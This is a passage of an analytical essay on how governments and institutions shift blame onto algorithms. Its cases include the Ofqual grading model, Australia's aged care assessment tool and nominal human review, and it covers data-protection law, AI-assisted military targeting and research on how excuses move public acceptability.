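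Blaming the computer hid the question of what age screening stops at, which someone in charge should have answered years earlier. Hunt doesn't seem to have been deliberately evading responsibility. He was acting on official advice, apologised, and drew attention to a problem that few people outside the health service knew about. Bartlett reports that the inquiry found "no one person" to blame.

The exam grades are a much better example of an excuse. After the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled exams and directed the regulator, Ofqual, to keep grades in line with earlier years. In each subject, teachers proposed a grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils. Ofqual's model calculated a spread of grades for the school from its past results, adjusted it for how well the current pupils had done at earlier stages, and assigned the grades in order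 of the teachers' ranking. A brilliant pupil at a school with weak past results could therefore lose a top grade because of other people's performance. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because there was too little data to use the model, and this favoured private schools.

On 13 August, A-level pupils in England learned that the model had lowered nearly 40 per cent of the grades their teachers had given them. Williamson abandoned the model four days later. On 26 August, Boris Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades.

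The model kept national results close to those of earlier years, as the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had asked. Calling the algorithm "mutant" wrongly suggests that it had developed a purpose nobody gave it. Ofqual chose the method and shares the blame. Its chief regulator resigned and the education department's most senior civil servant lost his job, while Williamson stayed in office for another year. The aim of keeping results stable was defensible, since teachers' predictions tend to be generous, and the share of top grades rose sharply once the government accepted them.

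### Why simple software is enough

Apart from the Dutch risk model, these systems applied fixed rules or conventional statistics that nobody would now market as AI. An excuse of this kind can work without an intelligent machine, but it needs a process that the affected person cannot check or that people hesitate to doubt.

Dividing by 26 is easy to check, but most Robodebt recipients couldn't see that the welfare agency had calculated their debts this way. Bednarz and Zalnieriute describe the calculations as printouts full of acronyms, designed for the staff who entered the data, which even tribunal members struggled to follow. In the Swedish student benefits programme they contrast with Robodebt, the arithmetic may have been just as simple, but officers explained variations in income and let people correct mistakes immediately.

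Officials can use AI's authority to support a decision without relying on its complexity. Browne describes how Tasmanian officials, facing doubts about the number of jobs a luxury hotel's developer had promised, said they had found the figure "reasonable" after using Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot. He doubts that Copilot was equipped to analyse the claim. If he is right, citing Copilot added no evidence but made the officials' judgement sound like the result of a test.

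### Australia's aged care algorithm

Australia has since built another automated system for a vulnerable group. Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025, funds care that helps older people stay in their homes. An assessor enters information about the applicant into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels. According to HelloCare (2025), the health department says this process is rule-based and not AI. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* argues that the label is irrelevant, because what matters is whether people can see how the system works and whether anyone is accountable for its decisions.

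Weisenberger (November 2026) claimed in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable* that assessors cannot change the tool's result, that one applicant in four never meets an assessor, and that nobody is responsible if the result is wrong. Official documents and testimony support the first two claims but not the third.

In May 2025, official guidance still let assessors adjust the results, as HelloCare notes. By October, officials were preparing to tell assessment organisations that assessors "must" accept the outcome for ongoing home support, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Assessors could override it only to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. The department planned to monitor overrides as part of managing its contracts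 with these organisations, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

The second claim is also roughly right. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate inquiry that assessors do about 24 per cent of assessments by phone.

The same hearing undermines the claim that nobody is responsible. Asked who had removed the power to override the algorithm, senior official Greg Pugh said the decision was "made by government". In its October talking points, the department instead told staff to say the change followed "clear legal guidance", because the Aged Care Rules 2025 did not allow a different classification. That was true, but the government had made those rules. Houston's school administrators had similarly adopted a system that prevented them from correcting a score.

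Officially, a human "assessment delegate" still decides the classification. Senator David Pocock asked what this person was for. Julia Atkinson, another official, answered that the assessor decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the information accurately represents the applicant. Assessors can also write free-text notes, which help with the care plan but do not affect the funding level.

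When newspapers reported applicants' complaints, the department replied that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice". The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* read this as blaming the assessors. The statement did not go that far, but it drew attention to what assessors had entered rather than to the formula. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, objected that the output can be wrong even when the input is right. An assessor blamed in that case would be a "moral crumple zone", someone held responsible for a result they had no power to change.

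### What the released documents show

The department's talking points also covered the question of how it could trust the algorithm without clinical judgement. Staff were to say that the algorithm was based on data from over 22,000 assessments. The documents include an independent review of those data by the consultancy Taylor Fry. The firm mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a system that would operate alongside funding assessments without setting the funding. Its review did not cover whether the algorithm could replace a human decision maker, and it urged the department to validate the data further.

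The figure of 22,000 was therefore accurate but did not answer the question. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had also used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm, which is a somewhat better answer.

The algorithm considers what a person can do, how well their needs are already met, and "compounding factors" that complicate their case. In an internal email of 19 October 2025, an official wrote that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". The official added that the published rules covered the first two parts but left out the equations for the compounding factors.

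The department did not publish information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026, almost a year later. Later that month the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The Ombudsman also found that the department had run the system unreasonably and had not complied with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations. One of these was to make business rules and algorithms available for experts to examine, which the mathematics had never prevented the department from doing.

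It is less clear whether the algorithm gives people the wrong amount. The Ombudsman did not test the algorithm's clinical results. Officials told the Senate inquiry that they had finished 181 internal reviews and changed 24 decisions, or 13 per cent, and Weisenberger gives the same percentage. This isn't an error rate for all applicants, since people who ask for a review are more likely to have a strong case. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold, but that measures dissatisfaction with the results, not their accuracy.

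In the *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care accepts that the government introduced the tool to make assessments consistent, but considers that it and other features of the programme also ration care and limit spending. This is a judgement about effects and does not prove a hidden motive. The department has itself said that funding is limited. A government may ration care, but voters can judge whether it has done so fairly only if ministers present the limits as their own decision.

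The same may happen in disability support. In July 2021 the government shelved a plan that critics called "robo-planning", which would have used scores to assign each disabled person one of 400 template budgets. Weisenberger says that a newer assessment, I-CAN, will again prevent assessors from changing the result, though the aged care documents cannot confirm this.

### The case for automatic rules

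In the department's defence of the aged care algorithm, Pugh told the Senate inquiry that, under the old system, people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved the highest level of home care for 20 to 25 per cent of recipients nationally, but for as many as 60 per cent in some places. Differences in need could explain part of that gap, though probably not all of it. Frail people who were assessed strictly also had a real grievance, though they probably never knew it.

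Bednarz and Zalnieriute also say that earlier automation in Australia's welfare agency prevented some of the worst mistakes as the agency lost experienced staff. They do not consider automation itself to have been the problem.

But a rule can be applied consistently and still be wrong, as Robodebt's was. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* concedes that experts disagree when they score the same person, but points out that the aged care tool combines 11 instruments whose errors compound. A government could let assessors override the result and still keep most of the consistency by requiring them to record their reasons and checking whether any of them override it unusually often.

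An official who reports a technical error may be telling the truth. The official's later actions show whether the error was real better than the explanation does. People who discover an unintended fault usually have a reason to fix it and to find everyone it affected. Robodebt's managers kept using the method after the tribunal had repeatedly ruled against it, which is hard to reconcile with an accident.

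### What brought an answer, and how soon

A-level pupils had their grades restored in four days. The correct explanation of the breast screening problem took about seven months to emerge. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and the full account came nearly eight years after the scheme began. Dutch parents waited years, and many were still waiting for compensation long after the government fell.

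The number of victims can't explain these differences. Officials can call each case an exception for much longer when a policy harms people separately. The pupils all received their results on the same morning, could compare them with their teachers' judgement, and had parents and schools to complain for them. People received Robodebt letters one at a time and were asked to account for wages from years before, and many must have wondered whether they had made a mistake themselves.

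Protest was enough to reverse the exam grades. In the slower cases, courts could stop an unlawful practice or award money, but only inquiries with access to internal documents could show who had chosen the practice. Australia's 2022 election brought in a government that set up the royal commission, whereas Dutch voters kept Rutte in power.

In aged care, the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. The Ombudsman recommended a broader power that would let delegates replace clinically inappropriate results, but the department has only "noted" that recommendation. For now, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, an assessment can be amended after the algorithm has run, which may produce a different classification. An assessor who thinks the algorithm is wrong therefore has a reason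 to adjust the description of the applicant until the algorithm gives a better result. The record would then show a change in the applicant's needs when the assessor actually disagreed with the government's rule.

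## Human approval without real control

In Australia's aged care system, a human "assessment delegate" officially decides each person's classification but cannot replace the algorithm's result. This is *nominal human review*, in which a person approves an automated output without the time, information or authority to change it. The delegate's signature is enough to show that a human formally made the decision, but it does much less to help an applicant learn the reasons, because the delegate may not know them and the decision isn't signed by the people who do.

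### How a reviewer loses control

Much of the decision is made before the reviewer sees anything. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, describes an "oversight fallacy", which is to attach accountability to the visible result when officials and contractors have already made the important choices: what the system should aim for, which data it would use and how it would trade one goal against another. Many troubling results come from systems that work exactly as intended, and in those cases a reviewer who looks for malfunctions will find none.

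Those earlier choices can also determine how carefully anyone reviews a case. Suppose a benefits office receives 20,000 applications a month and a program scores each one for risk of fraud. Managers set the score above which an officer must consider refusing the claim, and officers have 500 hours a month to review these cases. If the threshold flags the riskiest 10 per cent, officers have 2,000 cases and 15 minutes for each. If managers lower it to flag 30 per cent, officers have 6,000 cases and five minutes for each. If reading a file takes ten minutes, officers no longer have time to read every file, even though their legal powers are the same.

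A score or ranked list usually comes without the reasoning behind it, and it can change what the reviewer pays attention to. Judges, law students and members of the public who took part in experiments with simulated court cases gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk score.

Software can also leave out an option. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release people, then removed "release" as a possible recommendation. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) cites an estimate that this halved the number of releases. The agency made the change in the software's settings, without the public notice and comment that US law usually requires for a binding rule.

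Disagreeing with software is often more work than agreeing with it. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, while an officer who agrees only has to click. In the benefits office with the lower threshold, if an override takes 25 minutes, it uses the time for five cases. Officers may also expect more trouble for a mistake they make by overriding the program than for one they make by following it.

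Agencies have a good reason to ask reviewers to justify overrides, since unexplained ones can be arbitrary or biased. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests also asking for a reason when the reviewer agrees with the program, which would make the two choices more equal. It also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the program's, and that someone audit a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping.

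The file records the approval as a human decision. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) points out that such a record doesn't show whether approval was the only practical choice. Talbert describes a subtler problem at the US Social Security Administration, where examiners of disability claims must use a program called eCAT. It takes them through a series of screens and generates the official explanation that judges later read. If eCAT doesn't let examiners use a legally valid line of reasoning, that reasoning won't appear in the explanation, and a court can't tell that the software excluded it. In the humanities grants case, by contrast, the prompt to ChatGPT preserved the official's criterion in his own words.

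### How often reviewers disagree with the machine

Governments have relied heavily on human review without much evidence that it works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

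Green argues that all three approaches have the same two flaws: people are bad at supervising algorithms, and the promise of supervision makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should have improved or rejected. In London, police officers who checked the matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Many policies recommend explaining how a program works, but explanations can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Judges in several American jurisdictions did overrule risk scores, but often to jail people the program had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score.

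Newer research is more encouraging, at least about judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies on risk scores in criminal courts, finds that judges often override the scores and that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. It describes the first randomised trial in a real court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but their decisions were not significantly more or less accurate than those of judges without them. Another study found that risk scores influenced judges less over time.

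Judges who agree with a program 70 per cent of the time would have reached many of the same results by themselves, so the agreement rate doesn't measure the program's influence. A reviewer who never disagrees might not be checking carefully, or the program might be very good. To measure its influence, researchers need to know what the same people would have decided without it, which is why a randomised trial is so useful.

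The type of reviewer may explain some of the conflicting results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. So officials may check a program's work more carefully when they expect to have to explain the decision themselves.

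Reviewers who often override AI recommendations may still miss the worst errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. An agency could therefore report many overrides while its reviewers let through the recommendations that most needed correcting.

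But human reviewers can improve on an algorithm's decisions. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, examined how child protection staff chose which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. Without the algorithm, staff investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than other children. The gap was smaller among staff who had the algorithm, and smaller than the researchers estimated it would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

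Most of this research measures whether human review makes decisions more accurate or fair, not whether it makes anyone accountable for them. A judge who overrules a risk score and unfairly jails someone has made a bad decision, but the judge is responsible for it, and the defendant knows whose reasons to challenge. Green's evidence is a strong argument against relying on judges to correct a faulty program, but it also shows that they have real control, unlike a reviewer with five minutes and no authority.

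Reviewers with less status than judges seem more likely to lose that control. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), talked to more than 30 employers about automated hiring between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them thought their software only supported human decisions, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The findings suggest that an organisation can end up with only nominal review without intending to deceive anyone, but they don't show how common this is, because the employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them.

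Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to give evidence that the planned human review works. The agency could use the system only after public review and approval. This would be slow, and the public might approve a harmful system anyway. But the explanation would have to come from the people who chose the objective and the threshold, rather than from whoever approved a particular case.

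### Blaming the reviewer

An organisation can use a nominal reviewer both as someone to blame and as a way to protect its software from criticism. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the system and the reputation of those who built or bought it.

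Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

The chief had a point, because a match was never enough evidence for an arrest, and Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But according to Green, the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, so officers using it would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches. The department's leaders chose to give them that task despite opposition from many people in the city. Disciplining two officers did not make the leaders explain that choice.

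Montgomery calls the moral crumple zone and the autonomous system "two settings on one switch". An institution can say that the system acted alone or that a human decided, whichever does it less harm. Montgomery's main examples come from two different companies. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for what it told a customer, whereas Workday, which sells hiring software, says that employers make the decisions.

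One organisation can also use both accounts. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers receive. The service has praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but has responded to criticism by calling it merely a "second opinion" that staff had to review. The service can therefore take credit for adopting the algorithm if it works well and blame employees for not catching its mistakes if it doesn't.

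The US government did something similar in the humanities grants case, when it said the acting chairman made the final decisions but attributed any classification by viewpoint to ChatGPT. The claims concerned different parts of the process, so they didn't directly contradict each other, but neither placed responsibility on the staff who had written the prompt and sent the letters.

This tactic works best when different audiences hear the two accounts. Someone who hears both can ask the organisation to support each one. If a human really made the decision, that person should be able to give reasons beyond the score. If staff were right to follow the program without checking, the people who approved it should be able to show how they tested it.

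### What the law counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows such decisions when a contract requires them, when a law authorises them or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

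Read literally, the word "solely" lets an organisation avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every output. European regulators have said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, but Green notes that the policies calling for "meaningful" review don't define the term.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed the loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how much each one counted, calling these trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that this could leave her without an explanation from anyone, since SCHUFA would have no duty to give one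 and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by Michalsons). The ruling relied on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court of Justice therefore considered how much the score mattered in practice, as well as who formally made the decision. Examining the score's practical effect is a better way to detect nominal human review than checking for a signature.

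It is still unclear how strong the reliance must be. A bank might try to stay outside the rule by having its staff depart from the score now and then. Green raises a similar objection to guidance that treats frequent agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping, because such guidance encourages overrides whether or not they improve decisions. The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a wider revision of digital laws. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states leaves out the proposal to weaken the article.

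Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in it. Since February 5, 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required organisations that make significant decisions in this way to tell people about them. They must also let people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision relied on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says a reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, consider the relevant information and have the authority to change the result. The reviewer must check every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. Designing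 the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. By this standard, an Australian aged care assessor who enters an applicant's details and then has to accept the result would not be meaningfully involved in the decision.

The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also produce a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. Ministers can shape the definition more directly by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, that state whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to close loopholes, but they could also declare that a quick approval is enough.

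The act already applies a much weaker test to the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. If a reviewer had that opportunity but never used it, the decision would apparently still not count as entirely automated.

### Decisions that AI only assists

Article 22C gives an applicant whom software rejects automatically the right to be told about the decision and to contest it. None of the article's safeguards apply if a human reviewer is meaningfully involved, even when AI strongly influenced the outcome. An applicant whom an official rejects after carefully considering a misleading score therefore has neither right under Article 22C, though general data protection law still applies.

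In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that an older principle of English public law can help fill this gap. In 1976 the education secretary ordered Tameside's newly elected council to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools, which selected pupils by ability. The council wanted to keep them. The minister doubted that it could select pupils in time for the new school year, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether the council could manage without their help. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, said that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

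Huq would apply this *duty to inquire* to AI. An official who relies heavily on a program's recommendation should check the facts of the case and also find out whether the program is suitable and reliable. The more the authority relies on the program, the more it should find out. This would make it harder for an authority to defend a decision merely by showing that an official had signed it.

The main weakness of this argument is that courts give public bodies wide freedom to decide what to investigate. They intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. It isn't enough that further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard can work for AI, because a rational decision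 that relies on a program may require information about the program's reliability.

Even if Huq is right, somebody has to bring a case. Applicants may not know that software influenced the official, because Article 22C doesn't entitle them to be told this when a human was meaningfully involved. The duty also applies only to public authorities, so it would not help someone a bank or private employer had turned down. It would be most useful to campaign groups and lawyers who already had evidence that an agency relied on an untested system.

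### Military targeting

Human approval is hardest to assess in war. Reviewers may have very little time, the records are usually secret, and the victim of a mistake may be dead. The laws of war still require an attacker to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm.

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a war on Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

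The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in June.

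Even if all these statements are true, they don't settle who should answer for the deaths. If the intelligence was out of date, the people responsible for updating and checking it have to explain why. If someone ignored a warning, investigators need to know who received it. If staff relied too much on AI, the commanders who set the pace of the attacks should explain how much checking they expected. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. A human's final approval doesn't show this either, without evidence of what that person knew and had time to check.

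The main dispute over AI targeting in Gaza is how much control the human reviewers had. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it.

The Israeli military denied this account in a statement to The Guardian. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists, and that the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

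Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that AI lets a state blame algorithmic "errors" and present civilian deaths as unintended. Responsibility is also spread among designers, engineers, officers and politicians, which creates the problem of many hands. Radeljić writes from the premise that Israel is committing genocide, which Israel denies. The argument about blame doesn't depend on that premise, but it describes what AI lets states do, which is weaker than evidence that Israel has done it. Radeljić acknowledges that military secrecy makes it difficult to trace a civilian's death to an algorithm's output.

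Israel told The Guardian that human analysts were in control. On Montgomery's switch, that is the alternative to blaming an algorithm. If Israel's statement is accurate, the analysts and their commanders are responsible for choosing the targets and should be able to give their reasons. If the officer's account is accurate, the approvals were close to nominal, and the responsibility lies mainly with whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough. Investigators could test both accounts against records of how long reviewers spent on each target, what information they saw and how often they rejected one, but only if the military kept such records and let someone independent read them.

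## How the range of acceptable policy moves

If an army keeps those records secret, the people who chose a target may never have to explain the choice, but the public may still condemn the strike. Anyone who claims that such an act has become acceptable needs a way to measure the change.

### What a shift would look like

Researchers can't observe the Overton window directly, so they measure things that should move with it: what people privately think, what they believe others think, what they will say or do in public, and how they treat someone who says it. These can change separately. Suppose 30 per cent of a town wants to end all immigration, but only 10 per cent would admit it to their neighbours. If the share who would admit it rises to 25 per cent while support stays at 30, the idea has become much more acceptable without becoming more popular.

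Fang and Innocenti (2023), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, measured acceptability by strong opposition, because they reasoned that politicians often avoid a policy that a minority hates, even when most voters like it. In August 2022 they showed 2,688 Americans a video explaining a carbon tax, a video reporting that 69 per cent of American adults supported efforts to make the country carbon neutral by 2050, both of these, or an unrelated video. The informative videos raised support for the tax by about 5 percentage points, from 63 per cent.

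Four to six months later, most of that difference had gone, largely because support had also grown among people who saw the unrelated video. But strong opposition was still about 5 points (roughly a quarter) lower among those who had seen both informative videos, even though many of them no longer remembered taking part. A campaign can therefore make a policy less risky for a politician to propose even if it doesn't win lasting supporters.

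An act carried out through an AI proxy could affect public norms in at least four ways. People may learn that others share a view, or they may gain an excuse for voicing it. An extreme proposal may make a less extreme one look moderate. An act that goes unpunished may also come to seem permitted.

### Learning what others think

People often keep quiet about their views because they misjudge what others think. In 1968, for example, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation. This misjudgment, which psychologists call *pluralistic ignorance*, can end quickly when an event such as an election reveals what people privately want.

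Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, tested this with 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in 2016, while Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city. The researchers told half the participants about the metropolitan result and the other half about the county result, and so changed how popular Trump seemed locally without lying to anyone.

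They then offered each participant a dollar to authorise a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, whose founder had written that European-American society needed "a European-American majority". The donation cost participants nothing. They assured half the participants that their choice would stay anonymous, and showed the others a message suggesting it might appear under their name on a website for local participants.

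Among those who had read that Clinton won, 30 per cent donated in private and 20 per cent in public. Among those who had read that Trump won, 31 per cent donated in private and 33 per cent in public. News of Trump's victory barely changed private donations but raised public ones to about the same level. It also raised participants' average estimate of how many local voters held anti-immigrant views from 42.6 to 50.1 per cent. Bursztyn and colleagues calculate that each extra point of perceived support increased public donations by 2.3 points, but they treat this figure cautiously because they asked for the estimates after the donation.

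In a second experiment, about 1,830 people who had identified themselves as Democrats each divided $2 with someone who had made the donation. They gave an average of 88 cents to people who had donated publicly in an area Trump had won, and 78 to 81 cents to other donors. Only 8 per cent of those paired with a public donor in a Trump area gave nothing, compared with 18 to 22 per cent in the other groups. The explanation is that a public donor in a Trump area might just be going along with the neighbours, so observers are less sure that the donor is a bigot. The result for average amounts is weaker than the result for the share who gave nothing, because the difference in amounts between public donors in Trump and Clinton areas narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

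The Pittsburgh experiment alone can't show whether Trump's victory removed a stigma or Clinton's created one. An earlier version, run in the weeks around the 2016 election, suggests that Trump's victory removed one.

An election signals what the public thinks because it counts millions of private choices. A minister's decision to screen visa holders with software gives no such evidence of public opinion, and if the minister then blames the software, people may infer that the minister expects them to disapprove. Officials who want to shift what people accept by signaling public support need evidence of that support, real or invented. AI can help fabricate it by generating fake public comments.

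### An excuse for saying it

Someone who knows that a view is unpopular may still voice it if they can give a respectable reason. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023), in *Justifying Dissent*, set this out in a simple model. Let *w* be the good that a person thinks a policy would do for society, and *t* their personal taste for it, which the audience may regard as prejudice. The person speaks if

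β(*w* + *t*) > γ(*T* − average *t*).

The left side is the person's satisfaction from speaking their mind. The right side is the damage to their reputation, where *T* is the audience's guess at *t* after hearing them. β and γ are the weights the person puts on each.

In an invented example, both weights are 1, and *w* and *t* are also 1, so speaking is worth 2. If the audience would conclude that the person's taste for the policy is 3 above average, the penalty is 3 and the person stays silent. Suppose a well-known study then gives a good reason to support the policy. The audience can attribute the person's view to the study, so its estimate of their taste falls to 1 above average. The penalty is now 1, which is less than the benefit of 2, so the person speaks, even if they had read the study long ago and it didn't change their views.

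To test this, the researchers recruited American Democrats and some independents in 2021 and 2022. Participants read a newspaper article in which a Princeton criminologist argued that more police officers on the street mean less violent crime. The 1,058 who agreed to join a campaign against defunding the police then decided whether to post a tweet about joining. The tweet had two versions, both linking to the article. In one, participants said they had seen the article before joining, and in the other, after joining. Both were true because everyone saw the article twice, but only the first version let readers think that the evidence had persuaded the participant.

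With that excuse, 66 per cent agreed to post, compared with 55 per cent without it. (The researchers never posted the tweets.) The wording made no significant difference for uncontroversial causes, such as protecting the Amazon rainforest or ending daylight saving time. When other participants could deny the person a $1 bonus, fewer also did so with the excuse (about 40 per cent) than without it (47 per cent).

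Conservatives responded in the same way. The share willing to tweet in favour of deporting all illegal Mexican immigrants rose from 47 to 64 per cent when the tweet implied that they had first seen a Fox News clip about crime.

An excuse seems to work better when its source is credible. When participants imagined citing a credible source, the excuse raised their willingness to post from 57 to 67 per cent. With a less credible source, it rose only to 62 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Bursztyn and colleagues expect an excuse to fail, or even backfire, if the audience thinks only prejudiced people would consult the source.

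An official could get excuses of this kind from an AI system with almost no effort. "The model found that these grants were wasteful" sounds like a reason that might have changed an official's mind. It would be a poor excuse if people knew the official had written the question to get that answer, as they did after a court published the prompt used to cancel humanities grants. Nobody seems to have tested whether people see a chatbot as more like a Princeton criminologist or a source that only partisans would trust.

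If excuses involving AI change which policies the public accepts, they probably do so much more when officials use AI to justify an act than when they use it to deny responsibility for one. An official who says "the analysis persuaded me" defends the policy and gives others an argument they can repeat, which an official who says "the computer did it" does not.

Extreme justifications can spread too. In an online experiment reported in *Extreme Justifications Fuel Polarization*, participants could share money equally or discriminate against a member of the opposing party. Those who saw other people's extreme justifications for discriminating discriminated more, especially when many others were already doing so. They also gave more extreme justifications themselves.

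### An extreme proposal beside a milder one

Glenn Beck's thriller described a tactic of using extreme options to make the ones between them look moderate. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* calls this kind of tactic a "mutant" form of Overton's theory and compares it to cinema drinks, where an absurdly large cup makes the medium seem sensible.

Six American survey experiments published in 2017 suggest that the tactic can work. Respondents considered a moderate liberal policy and a moderate conservative one, and some also saw a more extreme policy. Adding the extreme option made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it. The experiments found no evidence that it changed respondents' own positions on the issue.

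The size of the effect varied between samples, perhaps because some respondents paid more attention than others. A survey also leaves out opponents' responses. In a real campaign, they would say the extreme proposal revealed what the moderates secretly wanted, which might make the milder policy look worse.

Someone using this tactic could disown the extreme proposal, because they don't have to defend it to gain from the comparison. A minister's office could release a harsh plan drafted by a chatbot, call it a technical mistake after an outcry, and publish a gentler one the next week. But people might not compare the two if they thought no one had ever meant to adopt the harsh plan. The experiments didn't test proposals that their supposed authors had withdrawn.

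### Acts that nobody punishes

The remaining route matters most for accountability. If an official breaks a norm and faces no consequences, others may conclude that the norm no longer applies. The closest evidence comes from research on what people infer when a powerful institution takes a position.

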